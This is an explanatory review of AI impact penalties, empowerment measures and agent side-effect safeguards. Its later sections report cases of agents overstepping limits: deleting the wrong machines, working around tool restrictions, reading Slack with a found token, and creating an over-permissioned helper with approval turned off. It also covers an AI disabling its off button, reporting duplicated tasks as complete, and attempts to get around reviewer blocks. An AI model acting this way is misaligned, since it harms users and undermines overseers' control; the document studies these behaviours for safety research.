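In a comment on Turner's post *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019), the researcher John Wentworth raised the problem that an AI required to preserve what people *expect* to achieve can do so by deceiving them. Turner agreed and added the example of a driver heading for a cliff. If the driver keeps thinking, he will realise where he is going, and his expectations will collapse. An AI penalised for that collapse has a reason to distract him. A better world model would make this worse, because the AI could predict exactly which remark would hold his attention.

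The obvious fix is to use the AI's forecast of what will really happen, so that accurate prediction helps solve the problem. Under that forecast, the driver's prospects are already terrible, and warning him improves them but distracting him doesn't.

Wentworth gives a harder example, in which some people believe in ghosts and want the ghosts to be happy. The AI could keep them believing that the ghosts are happy, but it can't predict the happiness of ghosts that don't exist, so somebody has to decide what respecting that wish would mean. Turner conceded that his definitions were not exact enough to serve directly as an AI's objective. Attainable utility preservation was supposed to avoid this problem by penalising behaviour that would catastrophically disempower people. But it detects such behaviour through the agent's own abilities, so it is open to the argument about helpers.

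### Measuring people's power directly

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, set out a measure that avoids using the agent's abilities as a stand-in. A goal is a set of situations, such as all those in which the vase is on the table. For each person $h$ and possible goal $g$, $C_h^g(s)$ is the discounted probability that the person will reach the goal from state $s$. The AI calculates this with its world model, allowing for human mistakes and for its own future behaviour. The person's power in bits is

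$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_h^g(s)^2$$

The exponent can be any number above 1, and they favour 2. Someone who can choose with certainty between two goals has $\log_2 (1 + 1) = 1$ bit of power. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, each leading to one of two different goals, she can reach any of four goals with probability 1/2. Her power is then $\log_2 (4 \times 1/4) = 0$ bits, because an exponent above 1 makes reliable control count for more than a wide range of gambles.

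This measure would detect the change to the storeroom lock, because the staff's ability to achieve any goal that involves the storeroom would drop to zero, whether the robot changed the lock itself or had a helper do it. It would also detect the chemical plant's poison if the AI's model includes the people downstream, since sick people can achieve less.

To cover a whole population, Heitzig and Potham combine everyone's power as

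$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

where a higher $\xi$ gives more protection to the least powerful. If $\xi$ is 1 and two people have one bit each, no gain to one of them can make up for taking the other's last bit. But with three people, large enough gains to two of them could. To stop any gain to 1,000 others from outweighing one person's loss, $\xi$ has to be about 10. So the designer has to make a moral decision about how much a minority may lose, and no forecast will make it.

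Most of their analysis concerns an AI that tries to increase people's power, which is far more ambitious than a side-effect penalty. They also mention a version closer to a penalty, in which the AI pursues another objective but must not let people's power fall below its starting level. They warn that this constraint might be impossible to satisfy.

The experimental evidence so far is slight. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) tested an earlier version in a small gridworld where a locked door blocked a person's way. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move aside.

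*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied a related idea to people writing software. A language model was trained to complete code only up to the point where the next step becomes hard to predict, leaving the real decision to the programmer. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78 percent of the time, and it made 38 percent fewer suggestions. This shows that a language model can learn to leave people room to choose without first inferring their goals. But the method selects which code to complete by how predictable it is, so the assistant might complete a routine command that deletes a database.

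Heitzig and Potham's measure avoids the mismatch between the agent's abilities and people's, so the simplest form of the helper argument doesn't apply to it. It also gives the AI no reason to distract the driver, because it depends on whether he will actually get where he wants to go.

The formula still has the problem of weights because it treats all goals alike. If the list included goals about dust, dust would cause the same trouble as it does for relative reachability. Heitzig and Potham name the choice of goals and the world model's level of detail as possible sources of failure. They suggest that the AI could weight the goals by what it learns about people's actual wishes, which would bring back value learning.

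Heitzig and Potham expect that the AI might also still deceive people about one another where the truth would leave everyone worse off. In a drought, for example, it might exaggerate to each household how much water the neighbours are saving, so that nobody gives up saving. This lie really would increase what people can achieve, so an AI with perfect predictions would still have reason to tell it. They propose an extra penalty on the gap between what people believe about each other and what the AI predicts.

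The measure also lacks the protection that attainable utility preservation gave the off switch. In Heitzig and Potham's analysis, the AI will usually let people pause it, but it will probably disable a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. They add that an AI that increases people's power may gain even more power for itself, for instance by doing research that only it can understand.

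### Which objections would better information remove?

The objections fall into three kinds, according to what it would take to answer them.

| Objection | Kind | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misses off-camera or delayed damage | Information | Accurate prediction |
| The robot breaks a vase that Alice never went near | Information | More evidence about what Alice cares about |
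| Every action changes next month's weather | Formula | Comparing probabilities or abilities instead of single futures |
| The robot locks people out but keeps its own access | Formula | Measuring people's abilities |
| The agent builds a helper that doesn't count | Formula | Measuring people's abilities or the state of the world |
| The AI distracts a driver to keep him hopeful | Formula | Using the AI's forecast instead of the driver's |
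| The plant prefers a little poison to a lot of oxygen | Conceptual | A judgement about what matters |
| An all-knowing AI can decide an election with a breakfast | Conceptual | A rule about which foreseeable effects count |
| A well-meant lie increases people's power | Conceptual | A judgement about honesty as well as power |

The problems with the formula look the most manageable, but fixing one can remove the protection against another. A penalty that counts the agent's own gains discourages the agent from disabling its off switch, but gives it a reason to build helpers. Changing the penalty to count only people's abilities would discourage building many of those helpers, but the agent would then have a reason to keep itself running.

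A designer could try to combine the two approaches by penalising the agent both for increasing its own power and for reducing anyone else's. The agent would then have no reason to disable its off switch, and a helper that locked people out would add to the penalty. A helper that did people no harm but refused to be switched off might still escape the penalty, unless the list of goals included being able to switch it off.

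## Can language models' judgements replace the old calculation?

In 2024, Turner suggested combining attainable utility preservation with a language model's value head, which estimates future reward, to train agents to check in before high-impact actions. The agent might then not have to learn a Q-function for each auxiliary goal by trial and error, because a language model already contains some information about most goals a person could name.

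*Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested value heads on mathematics problems. Each head read part of a solution and predicted how likely a particular language model was to finish it correctly. The errors were about the same size for models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and they varied sharply between training runs.

Shan and colleagues got better estimates by training a model on actual outcomes and having it reason in writing before giving a number. It picked the best of eight ways to continue a solution 33 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a value head and 12.5 percent for guessing. GPT-5, which they only prompted for estimates, did much worse, with a mean squared error of 0.129 against the trained model's 0.051. They think GPT-5 had too little information about the abilities of the model it was evaluating.

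Estimates of attainable utility would have the same problem, since what an agent can still achieve depends on the agent. A judge that wrongly predicts that a robot can mend vases will rate breaking one as doing little harm. Such a judge is also unusually easy to train in mathematics, because researchers can check every final answer.

### Scores in place of attainable values

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, William Overman and Mohsen Bayati avoid estimating attainable values at all. A language model gives each possible action $a$ a utility $U(s,a)$, which says how useful the action would be for the task. Several other models, called overseers, also score each action. One action in every situation is the safe default, $a_0$. The penalty adds up how far each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for the default:

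$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\right|$$

Here $q_i$ is the score from overseer $i$. The agent takes the action with the highest $U(s,a) - \lambda\,\Delta(s,a)$. The penalty $\Delta$ is the old one with scores in place of the Q-functions and no normalising division.

Suppose a character in a game has to get past a town gate. Bribing the guard has a utility of 8, joining a merchant's convoy 7, and waiting until morning, the default, 5. The overseers' scores differ from their scores for waiting by a total of 20 points for the bribe and 2 for the convoy. After the penalty, the bribe is worth $8 - 20\lambda$, the convoy $7 - 2\lambda$ and waiting 5. With $\lambda$ at 0, the character bribes the guard. Above about 0.06 it joins the convoy, and from 1 upwards it waits.

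### Finding λ by experience

Designers used to set $\lambda$ by hand, often by starting high and lowering it until the agent did something useful. Lindner and colleagues explain how this can fail. Suppose a robot behaves well only when $\lambda$ is between 0.12 and 0.18, and the designer lowers it by 0.1 at a time. The robot stands still at 0.2 and breaks the vase at 0.1. Smaller steps would find the useful range, but the designer doesn't know in advance how small to make them. $\lambda$ also has to convert between the units of the penalty and the reward, which may be on unrelated scales.

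They mention another way to think about $\lambda$, as the price that corresponds to a limit. At the right price, an agent that pays for its side effects behaves like one that must keep them below a fixed amount. Most people would find it easier to name the limit than the price. Overman and Bayati let the designer do this and have the agent find the price as it works:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

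The loss $\ell_t$ is 1 if the agent's last action was a violation and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the target rate of violations, and $\eta$ is the step size. If $\eta$ and $\alpha$ are both 0.1, a violation raises $\lambda$ by 0.09 and a clean step lowers it by 0.01. The rises and falls balance when one step in ten is a violation.

The rule comes from conformal decision theory, a method for keeping a long-run error rate below a chosen level without assuming anything about which situations will arise. Adding up the changes over $T$ steps shows that the average loss is exactly $\alpha + (\lambda_T - \lambda_0)/(\eta T)$. And $\lambda$ cannot keep climbing. Above some level $\bar\lambda$ the agent always takes the default, which by assumption is never a violation, so $\lambda$ falls again. The average loss is therefore at most

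$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{T}$$

At the town gate, $\bar\lambda$ is 1. If $\lambda$ starts at 0, the guarantee is 21 percent after 100 steps and 11.1 percent after 1,000.

The rule can also permit unnecessary violations. Suppose the character comes to the same gate every day and $\lambda$ has reached 0.05. It bribes the guard, which raises $\lambda$ to 0.14. Nine trips with the convoy bring $\lambda$ back to 0.05, and the character bribes the guard again. The bribes continue indefinitely at exactly the target rate, although a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.06 would have ended them with a loss of one point of utility every ten days. The formula as written even lets $\lambda$ fall below 0 after a long run without violations, which gives the agent a bonus for departing from the default. A floor at zero would prevent that without weakening the guarantee.

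Adjusting $\lambda$ is most useful when the danger changes over time. Overman and Bayati built a gridworld in which eight species fill the cells in summer and thin out in winter, and the agent harms a species by entering a cell it occupies. They compared their rule for adjusting $\lambda$ with attainable utility preservation at a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.2. Both versions used real attainable values, with one auxiliary reward per species for sparing it. The adjusting agent earned a total reward of 70 and the fixed one 62, at nearly equal violation rates of 22.9 and 22.5 percent.

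In a 70-step winter run, the fixed agent once waited 33 steps in a row and visited only 19 cells. The adjusting agent visited 36 cells but did more harm (55 against 19), because it took more risks in the safer season. A designer could also set $\lambda$ this way with the original penalties, if something reports violations as they happen.

### The text-game test

MACHIAVELLI is a collection of text adventures in which the player often gains by behaving badly. At each step the player chooses among about five actions. People have annotated the games for 13 kinds of ethical violation, such as stealing, spying and betrayal.

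Overman and Bayati had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play the games and rate how useful each action would be. Five overseers, all running the weaker model Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the actions from 0 to 10 for harm, honesty, respect for others' autonomy, fairness and trust. Separate calls to Sonnet 4.5 counted how many kinds of violation each action involved. The games have no "do nothing" option, so the action with the lowest count became the default. An action's loss was its count minus the default's, so it was zero when every option was equally bad.

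They ran each setting ten times for 100 steps. The table gives the averages for two games.

| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the default | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
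| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a target of 10 percent halved the violations and lowered the reward by about 9 percent, a difference smaller than the spread between runs. With a 15 percent target, the penalty did not lower the reward. The reward fell more in *Pendragon Rising*, where the 10 percent target lowered it by almost a quarter.

The violation rates came close to their targets even though the experiment did not quite meet the conditions of the proof. The proof assumes no loss is greater than 1, but an action with three extra violations has a loss of 3 and raises $\lambda$ by 0.29. The same argument works for larger losses if we allow a bigger excess early on.

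### How much of the old idea is left?

The agent in these games did not have to work out a baseline or decide which effects matter, because the violation counts supplied the default and the researchers told each overseer what to care about. Since the default depended on the counts, they were also available for every action before the agent chose. The agent could have taken the most useful of the actions with the lowest count. By the paper's measure, it would then have had no violations, without overseers or $\lambda$. So the test is good evidence that the rule for $\lambda$ hits its target, but weak evidence that a penalty can catch harm nobody has listed.

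In ordinary use, the detector might catch violations only after they happen. For example, a company could make "ask an engineer" the default and learn of violations from complaints. If reports arrive up to $D$ steps late, the guarantee's bound on the average loss rises by only $D/T$. Random errors in the reports matter little if they average out. Consistently missing half of all violations is more serious, because $\lambda$ will then settle where the reported rate is 10 percent and the real rate is 20 percent.

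The penalty depends just as much on what the overseers detect. If their total scores for the bribe and for waiting differed by 2 points instead of 20, $\lambda$ would have to reach 1.5 before the character chose to wait. Raising it that far from 0 takes at least 17 violations. If the scores were identical, no value of $\lambda$ would make the character wait.

Scores for an action can also miss its effect on future options, which the original penalties were designed to measure. An office agent might ask for access to one more database every week, always with a plausible reason. An overseer that checks for honesty and harm may rate each request about the same as making no request, so the penalty stays near zero while the agent gains control of the company's records. Attainable utility preservation could register each of those gains, which it counts because a more capable agent may be harder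 to correct. A higher honesty score doesn't make an agent harder to correct, yet the new formula still penalises an action that the overseers consider better than the default.

In other cases the overseers should do better than the old formulas. A language model would probably object to a robot that locks the staff out of a storeroom, or to a chemical plant that chooses a little poison over a lot of oxygen, because it has learned from human writing that people mind these things. It does not need to detect the damage through changes in the agent's own abilities.

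In *Planning without Search*, Hong, Dragan and Levine (2025) built something closer to the original attainable values. They trained a small network on records of a language-model agent's past conversations and web sessions. The network estimates the chance of reaching any particular outcome, given the situation and a planned strategy. In one persuasion task, it predicts a 40 percent chance that an appeal to a charity's credibility will reassure the listener and a 30 percent chance that the listener will distrust the agent for being vague. The agent uses these forecasts to revise its strategy.

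To compute a penalty, one could query the same network about a few hundred outcomes, such as "the customer's records can be restored", once for the action and once for the default, and add up the differences. Hong and colleagues did not try this. Their network learned from outcomes that occurred in the recordings, so its predictions might be unreliable for rare disasters. A penalty could also use the measure in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025), which uses records of an agent's behaviour to estimate how much the agent can influence future states. This might reveal the office agent's growing control even if each request looked innocent.

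The guarantee covers only the average violation rate, whichever scores a designer uses. A disaster that happens once in 10,000 steps adds 0.01 percentage points to that rate, and $\lambda$ rises only after the disaster, by the same 0.09 as for a petty theft. Overman and Bayati say their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should work alongside checks on individual actions. Turner designed the original penalty mainly to prevent a single catastrophic loss of control, so replacing it with this method would give up much of its purpose.

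### Low impact as one rule among five

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the penalty a more modest role. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or switch it off. Nayebi's agent has five separate objectives, weighted in order of importance: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing the task. For the fourth, the agent pays a penalty of

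$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{b}[u_i] - \mathbb{E}_{b'}[u_i]\,\Big|$$

where $b$ is what the agent now believes about the state of the world, $b'$ is what it expects to believe after the step, and each $u_i$ is an auxiliary utility between 0 and 1. Suppose one utility is 1 if a vase is whole and another is 1 if the off switch works. An action with a 70 percent chance of breaking the vase and no effect on the switch has a penalty of $(0.7 + 0)/2 = 0.35$.

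This calculation looks only one step ahead and assumes away most of the difficulties that held the original penalties back. It assumes that the agent has a simulator that gives the next state, and that the no-op leaves the world unchanged, so the baseline is the present state. In the sushi restaurant, where a customer eats the dish while the agent waits, this baseline would count the meal as the agent's impact. The designer also has to supply the auxiliary utilities, though the proofs do not depend on which ones the designer chooses.

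The impact penalty contributes little to Nayebi's main theorem. The agent can wait for a person's approval, shut itself down, or act at once, which disables the off switch. Deference has so much weight that waiting is always the best policy. The person then decides whether the action goes ahead, and the penalty only helps the agent choose which truthful message to send while it waits. The proof assumes that some truthful message has no impact.

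Over many steps, large later rewards could outweigh an immediate safety rule. Nayebi shows that a designer can prevent this by adjusting the weights alone only if the agent heavily discounts future rewards. If the smallest impact penalty is 1, the discount factor has to be below 1/3, so a reward three steps away counts for less than a twenty-seventh of its value. If the smallest penalty is 0.1, the limit is about 0.05. The agents in SafeLife used a discount factor of 0.97. For higher discount factors, Nayebi proposes capping the rewards.

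The theory addresses the problem of a helper that escapes the penalty by requiring any new agent the first one starts to inherit all five objectives. This requirement would not cover a person the agent persuades to act for it. For language models, Nayebi suggests measuring impact as a distance between internal representations, which takes a single pass through the network. The paper is theoretical and does not test this, and the planning experiments with LeWorldModel showed that such distances can give the features that matter very poor weights.

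### Asking a person when the score is high

Nayebi's agent asks before every action, which would soon exhaust the person answering. Lindner and colleagues had earlier proposed that an agent ask the designer for feedback only when the penalty is high, instead of subtracting the penalty from the reward. They thought this would help most when an action would earn task reward but also incur a penalty.

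A mistake in the measure does less harm if a large change prompts the agent to ask a person instead of incurring a penalty. An ordinary penalty discourages the chemical plant from capturing carbon dioxide and the website agent from renewing its certificate, because both are large changes. If the agent asks, a person can approve the action in a few seconds, and the formula no longer has to distinguish good changes from bad ones. The designer still has to choose a number, the threshold for asking, but setting it a little too low leads to extra questions rather than stopping the agent from acting.

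The person can still get too many questions. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 actions would do serious harm, and that the threshold flags 9 of them along with 2 percent of the harmless ones. The person then gets about 209 questions per 10,000 actions, and only 9 are about harmful actions. Somebody who has just approved twenty harmless actions may not read the next question carefully.

Recent guards for software agents keep the number down by checking only whether an action can be undone. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) traces this concern back to relative reachability. *POLAR* (2026) uses written rules to score each call an agent makes to a tool. A call that another call can exactly reverse gets the full score, one that the agent can only partly make up for gets less, and one that uses something up or affects the outside world gets 0. This is closer to the old unreachability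 penalty than to relative reachability, because deleting one record and deleting all of them both score 0. Treating the two the same matters less if the guard asks a person before acting, since the person can see how many records would be deleted.

*Can You Undo It?* tested a similar guard on 2,158 recorded runs. The guard required approval for the harmful action in all 29 runs where an attack could be traced to a particular action, while a simpler rule that only distinguished reading from writing did so in 18. The guard added nine requests for approval across 1,209 harmless runs. However, its ratings are open to dispute, since they matched only 75 of the 148 ratings that a reviewer settled on with AI assistance.

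The person also needs to know what they are approving, and the question "May I run this command?" includes little of that information. Unlike a low score for "trust", a penalty based on future options could supply it, because the penalty is a sum over separate goals. For example, the agent could report that the command will not affect new orders but will cut the chance of recovering last month's records from 95 percent to 10 percent.

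## Do agents that understand instructions still need a penalty?

An agent that can explain to a person what a command will do might also be able to judge whether the person would mind. This is the strongest argument that impact penalties are no longer needed. The penalties stood in for the wishes that designers could not write down. A language model has already learned many of these, including, as Turner pointed out, that somebody who asks for a clean room also wants the vases left unbroken. If a request is ambiguous, the designer can add "ask before you delete anything", which takes seconds to write and needs no baseline, auxiliary goals or penalty weight.

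Recent models largely bear this out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of agents using email, messaging, sales and project-management software. Ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions gave the agents many chances to do damage, but every task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran each model with and without a confirmation policy, written instructions about when to stop and get the user's approval, such as before making a purchase or sending certain messages.

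| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

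OpenAI trained Astra, the newer model, to be careful with consequential actions, and its rate of destructive actions was zero even without the policy. The policy cut the older model's unauthorised transactions by four fifths but its data leaks by just over a third, and it didn't reduce Astra's leaks. Perhaps leaks are harder to prevent with a rule because they can look like ordinary replies, whereas purchases are easy to specify. OpenAI made these tests deliberately difficult, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

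### Misreading, misprediction and going ahead anyway

An agent can cause an unwanted effect because it misunderstands the request, mispredicts the result, or foresees the result and acts anyway. The vase-breaking robot in the early papers is an example of the third case, since its reward doesn't penalize breaking the vase.

OpenAI's earlier system card for GPT-5.6 describes an agent that misread its instructions. A user authorised it to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers running on a server). The agent couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose three other machines without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working copies of code. It later acknowledged that some work might be lost. OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour in coding to overeagerness and to a permissive reading of instructions, where the agent treats an action as acceptable unless somebody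 has clearly forbidden it.

Office agents make similar mistakes. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on imitations of Gmail, Slack, and Google Calendar, Docs and Drive. When asked for a one-time clean-up of a mailbox, Claude Opus 4.6 created more than 23 permanent filters. When asked to lock down sensitive files, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also removed public access to a blog draft that its owner had shared on purpose.

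An agent can avoid acting on a misread instruction by asking the user something like "I can't find those machines. Did you mean these?" An impact penalty is a poor substitute for asking, because deleting the wrong three machines would change the world about as much as deleting the right three.

Misprediction is a different kind of failure. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* covers Anthropic's October 2026 report on unintended actions by its models. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of an online form. The model understood the instruction but submitted the form several times because it wrongly expected the website to show another confirmation page.

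*The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026) collects users' reports of lost files, including one from the company founder Matt Shumer, who said that GPT-5.6 Sol wiped nearly everything on his Mac during a clean-up task. OpenAI said such deletions happened when the model tried to change the home folder setting to point to a temporary folder and deleted the user's actual home folder by mistake. A penalty calculated from the same wrong prediction would have been close to zero. Better predictions would help, and so would a trial run or a backup.

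In most of the cases Anthropic described, the model met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. For example, models reached public data that agencies charge for, and one ran commands on a university's server through a flaw in a script. Anthropic judged that these cases had "minimal real-world impact" (Ghaffary, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*). According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, the company is now removing or fixing training environments that reward models for getting around tool restrictions. This is the same problem as the vase example, and the remedy is to change what training rewards or to take away the agent's ability to do the damage.

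Clearer instructions can also help a lot. The UK's AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity tests where internet access seemed to be on by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked targets outside the test in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Much of the problem was therefore probably that Astra interpreted its instructions too permissively. Astra often suspected that the setting was simulated, and the institute couldn't tell how much this affected its behaviour.

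It isn't always possible to tell whether an agent misread an instruction or went ahead anyway. In one ClawsBench task, a legal document said not to amend any contracts until the client had received notice. In one software set-up, Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed this instruction, decided it was the kind of planted instruction its safety rules told it to ignore, and amended all five contracts. That could count as either. The agent's written reasoning showed what had happened, but OpenAI found Astra less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

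### How often do agents do harm?

ClawsBench has 24 safety tasks, in which an agent gets a negative score for a harmful action such as sharing a confidential file. Agents given full instructions for using the software scored below zero in 7 to 33 percent of these trials, depending on the model and set-up. Li and colleagues wrote the tasks to elicit violations, so ordinary office work should produce fewer.

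More capable models weren't consistently safer. In the one set-up that all six models shared, Opus 4.6 completed 63 percent of the ordinary tasks and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 39 percent, yet both acted unsafely in 23 percent of the safety trials. GPT-5.4 had the lowest unsafe rate, 7 percent, partly because it sometimes refused to do anything. Without the instructions, all the models had unsafe rates of 4 percent or less but completed at most 8 percent of their ordinary tasks. A very high penalty weight also makes an agent safe by keeping it from doing much.

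Newer models take destructive actions less often. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's published results, reports rates of 18 to 25 percent for Claude Mythos Preview and 40 to 48 percent for Opus 4.6 on one set of difficult coding tests that started the model partway through.

For a more typical sample, OpenAI took 54,218 past internal coding tasks and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce the next turn, with another model simulating the software's responses. A monitor flagged behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged Astra 34 times (0.063 percent) and Sol 73 times (0.135 percent). Astra mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test, but the gap remained in tasks where neither model mentioned this. At Astra's rate, a million such tasks would still produce about 630 flags.

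### When the agent can't know what happened

Some side effects happen because the agent lacks information that it can't get from understanding the request. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) studied what agents do when a request, such as charging a customer, times out. The charge may have failed, gone through without the confirmation arriving, or still be in progress. If the agent tries again, the customer may pay twice.

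Li ran nine models through 25,930 simulated episodes. When told to do everything exactly once, the strongest models usually checked the records before trying again. If the confirmation was lost but the records showed the charge, they duplicated the charge in only 0.5 percent of episodes. That rose to 56 percent when the first request was still on its way, and to 74 percent when the network had delivered the request twice.

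Li proved that checking can't solve the problem of late requests. An agent that always completes the task within ten minutes must resend the request within that time if the first one fails. If the first request is instead slow and arrives after fifteen minutes, the records look the same until then, so the agent still sends the second request and both go through. Waiting longer works only if the delay has a known limit. In one of Li's conditions, delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so about 13 percent of the slow requests would still be outstanding after an hour.

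The solution is an idempotency key, a label that the agent attaches to a request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the original result instead of acting again. When every service accepted keys, agents used them in 98 percent of episodes, and the overall rate of duplicates fell from 28 to 4 percent.

An impact penalty would not have distinguished the charge the user wanted from the accidental second one, because each takes the same amount from the customer compared with doing nothing. Asking the agent afterwards wouldn't have revealed the mistake either, since agents reported the task as complete in 90 percent of the episodes where they had duplicated something.

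### Labelling what each tool does

If an agent's tools do a limited number of things, a designer can label the dangerous tools in advance. *Small agents should know what their tools do* tests this in EffectWorld, a simulated office with 18 tools for contacts, calendar, email and tasks. Each tool has one of four labels. A *pure* tool only calculates, a *read* tool looks something up, a *write* tool makes a change that can be undone, and a *destructive* tool makes one that can't. Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipient may already have read it.

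With these labels, a program can check a recording of the agent's actions without a human judge or another AI. The agent has to get the user's approval before a destructive action, avoid repeating actions such as sending an email, and read data before changing it. The program also fails any run in which the agent changed something outside the goal. That check amounts to a small impact measure with the starting state as its baseline. It works because only the agent changes the simulated office and every task comes with a list of what should change.

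The main experiments used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with plain instructions to confirm anything irreversible. The model still made 94 unconfirmed deletions and sends in 498 tasks, and it changed unrelated items in 10 percent of the tasks. After training on correct examples, it had no violations on these tasks, and its success rate rose from 53 to 99 percent. On a harder set, which included new kinds of task in the same office, violations fell from 0.15 per task to 0.003.

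The researchers then moved the model to an online shop with 17 tools it had never seen. Two versions of the training raised its success rate from 74 percent to 79 and 83 percent, but unapproved purchases, cancellations and refunds rose from 7 in 547 tasks to 37 and 24. A further version, which also taught the model to decline requests that the available tools couldn't serve, led to 64 such actions. Training also increased unconfirmed destructive calls in three other small models, from 1 to 45, from 2 to 6 and from 2 to 39.

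The models had probably learned to ask before using tools with particular names. To prevent this, the researchers wrote the labels into the tool descriptions and varied the office tools' names during training. Unconfirmed actions in the shop fell only from 24 to 19, a drop that could be due to chance.

These models have at most 4 billion parameters, and larger ones seem better at carrying caution over to new situations. In a test that OpenAI built after training Astra, an automatic reviewer had just blocked one of the agent's actions. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5 percent of runs and Astra in none. When the barrier was an ordinary one, such as an access-denied error, Astra looked for a way around it in 19 percent of runs, compared with 64 percent for Sol.

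Labels of this kind already exist outside research. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's maker label it as read-only or destructive, though under the specification these labels are advisory. *Small agents should know what their tools do* cites a census of 98,291 tools, which found that such labels are widespread but too coarse to show what a particular call will do.

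### Permissions and undo

A tool with many uses is harder to label. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) warns that a simple-looking request like "clean the folder" can involve commands that permanently delete data. OpenAI had noticed that its coding agents were more likely to attempt such commands when they found edits the user had made in the meantime. It therefore added a simulated user who made conflicting edits during training, and rewarded the agent for preserving those edits.

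An agent that undoes its user's edits is interfering, as the impact literature uses the word. OpenAI dealt with this by rewarding the right behaviour directly, which didn't require choosing a baseline. According to a copy of the results on OwnYourAI, the new model scored 0.88 for avoiding destructive actions, up from 0.76 for its predecessor.

OpenAI's coding agents also run by default in a sandbox that disables network access and lets them edit files only in the current project. These limits don't depend on what the agent understands or wants, so they prevent it from deleting files outside the project even if it misreads the instruction, mispredicts the effects or goes ahead anyway. All the deletions in *The Agentic Blast Radius* happened in a mode that gives the agent full access, without the sandbox or approval steps. This is weak evidence, because it comes from scattered reports and doesn't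 account for how many people used each mode.

Restricting an agent's permissions makes it somewhat less useful. Users asked OpenAI for control over internet access because agents often need to go online to install software. A sandbox also doesn't protect the project the agent is working on.

Anthropic has similarly concluded that it should rely on several safeguards. According to the Tribune, the company believes training alone may not prevent unintended actions. After finding the incidents, it cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations and built tools that detect and block unsafe behaviour. In tests, the tools blocked every reported case, but Anthropic already knew about those cases.

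Undo is most useful when an agent mispredicts what an action will do, because nobody has to foresee the mistake. It can restore a folder from a backup, but it can't make someone forget an email they have read. Even an action that seems to have been reversed may not be fully undone. Li still counts a double charge as a duplicate after it is refunded, because the customer had paid twice until the refund.

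All these methods require somebody to name kinds of harm in advance, which impact measures were supposed to make unnecessary. But the list is much shorter than a list of objects to protect, such as vases, because it names actions instead. For example, one label on the delete tool protects every file. The methods also need few resources, and a company's staff can read a confirmation policy and object to it, which would be much harder with a penalty built from hundreds of learned values.

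But a list of forbidden actions can still be incomplete. In another of Anthropic's cases, the instructions barred Claude Haiku 4.5 from steps such as logging in or sharing personal information, but didn't mention submitting forms. Search Engine Journal reports that the model sent a police website an invented tip about an unsolved homicide, which the police system marked as spam.

A robot arm poses a more basic problem for labels, because the same push can move a chair or knock over a vase. Each push therefore needs its own label based on its predicted effects, and impact measures were designed to provide that label.

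### What would a general penalty catch?

The best candidates for a penalty are actions that destroy nothing but give the agent more power. In one run of OpenAI's simulation, the user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret token in a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages as that service. A rule about destructive actions would not apply, because reading a message leaves it unchanged. As with the robot that copied the keys to every room, attainable utility preservation could detect the new access, but relative reachability would not.

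In another run, Astra set up a helper that ran every hour to fix failing code checks, gave it far broader permissions than the job required and turned off approval for individual actions. Attainable utility preservation would penalise this if Astra could use the helper for other purposes. It might not penalise Astra for creating a helper that pursued only its original job, as in Armstrong's argument.

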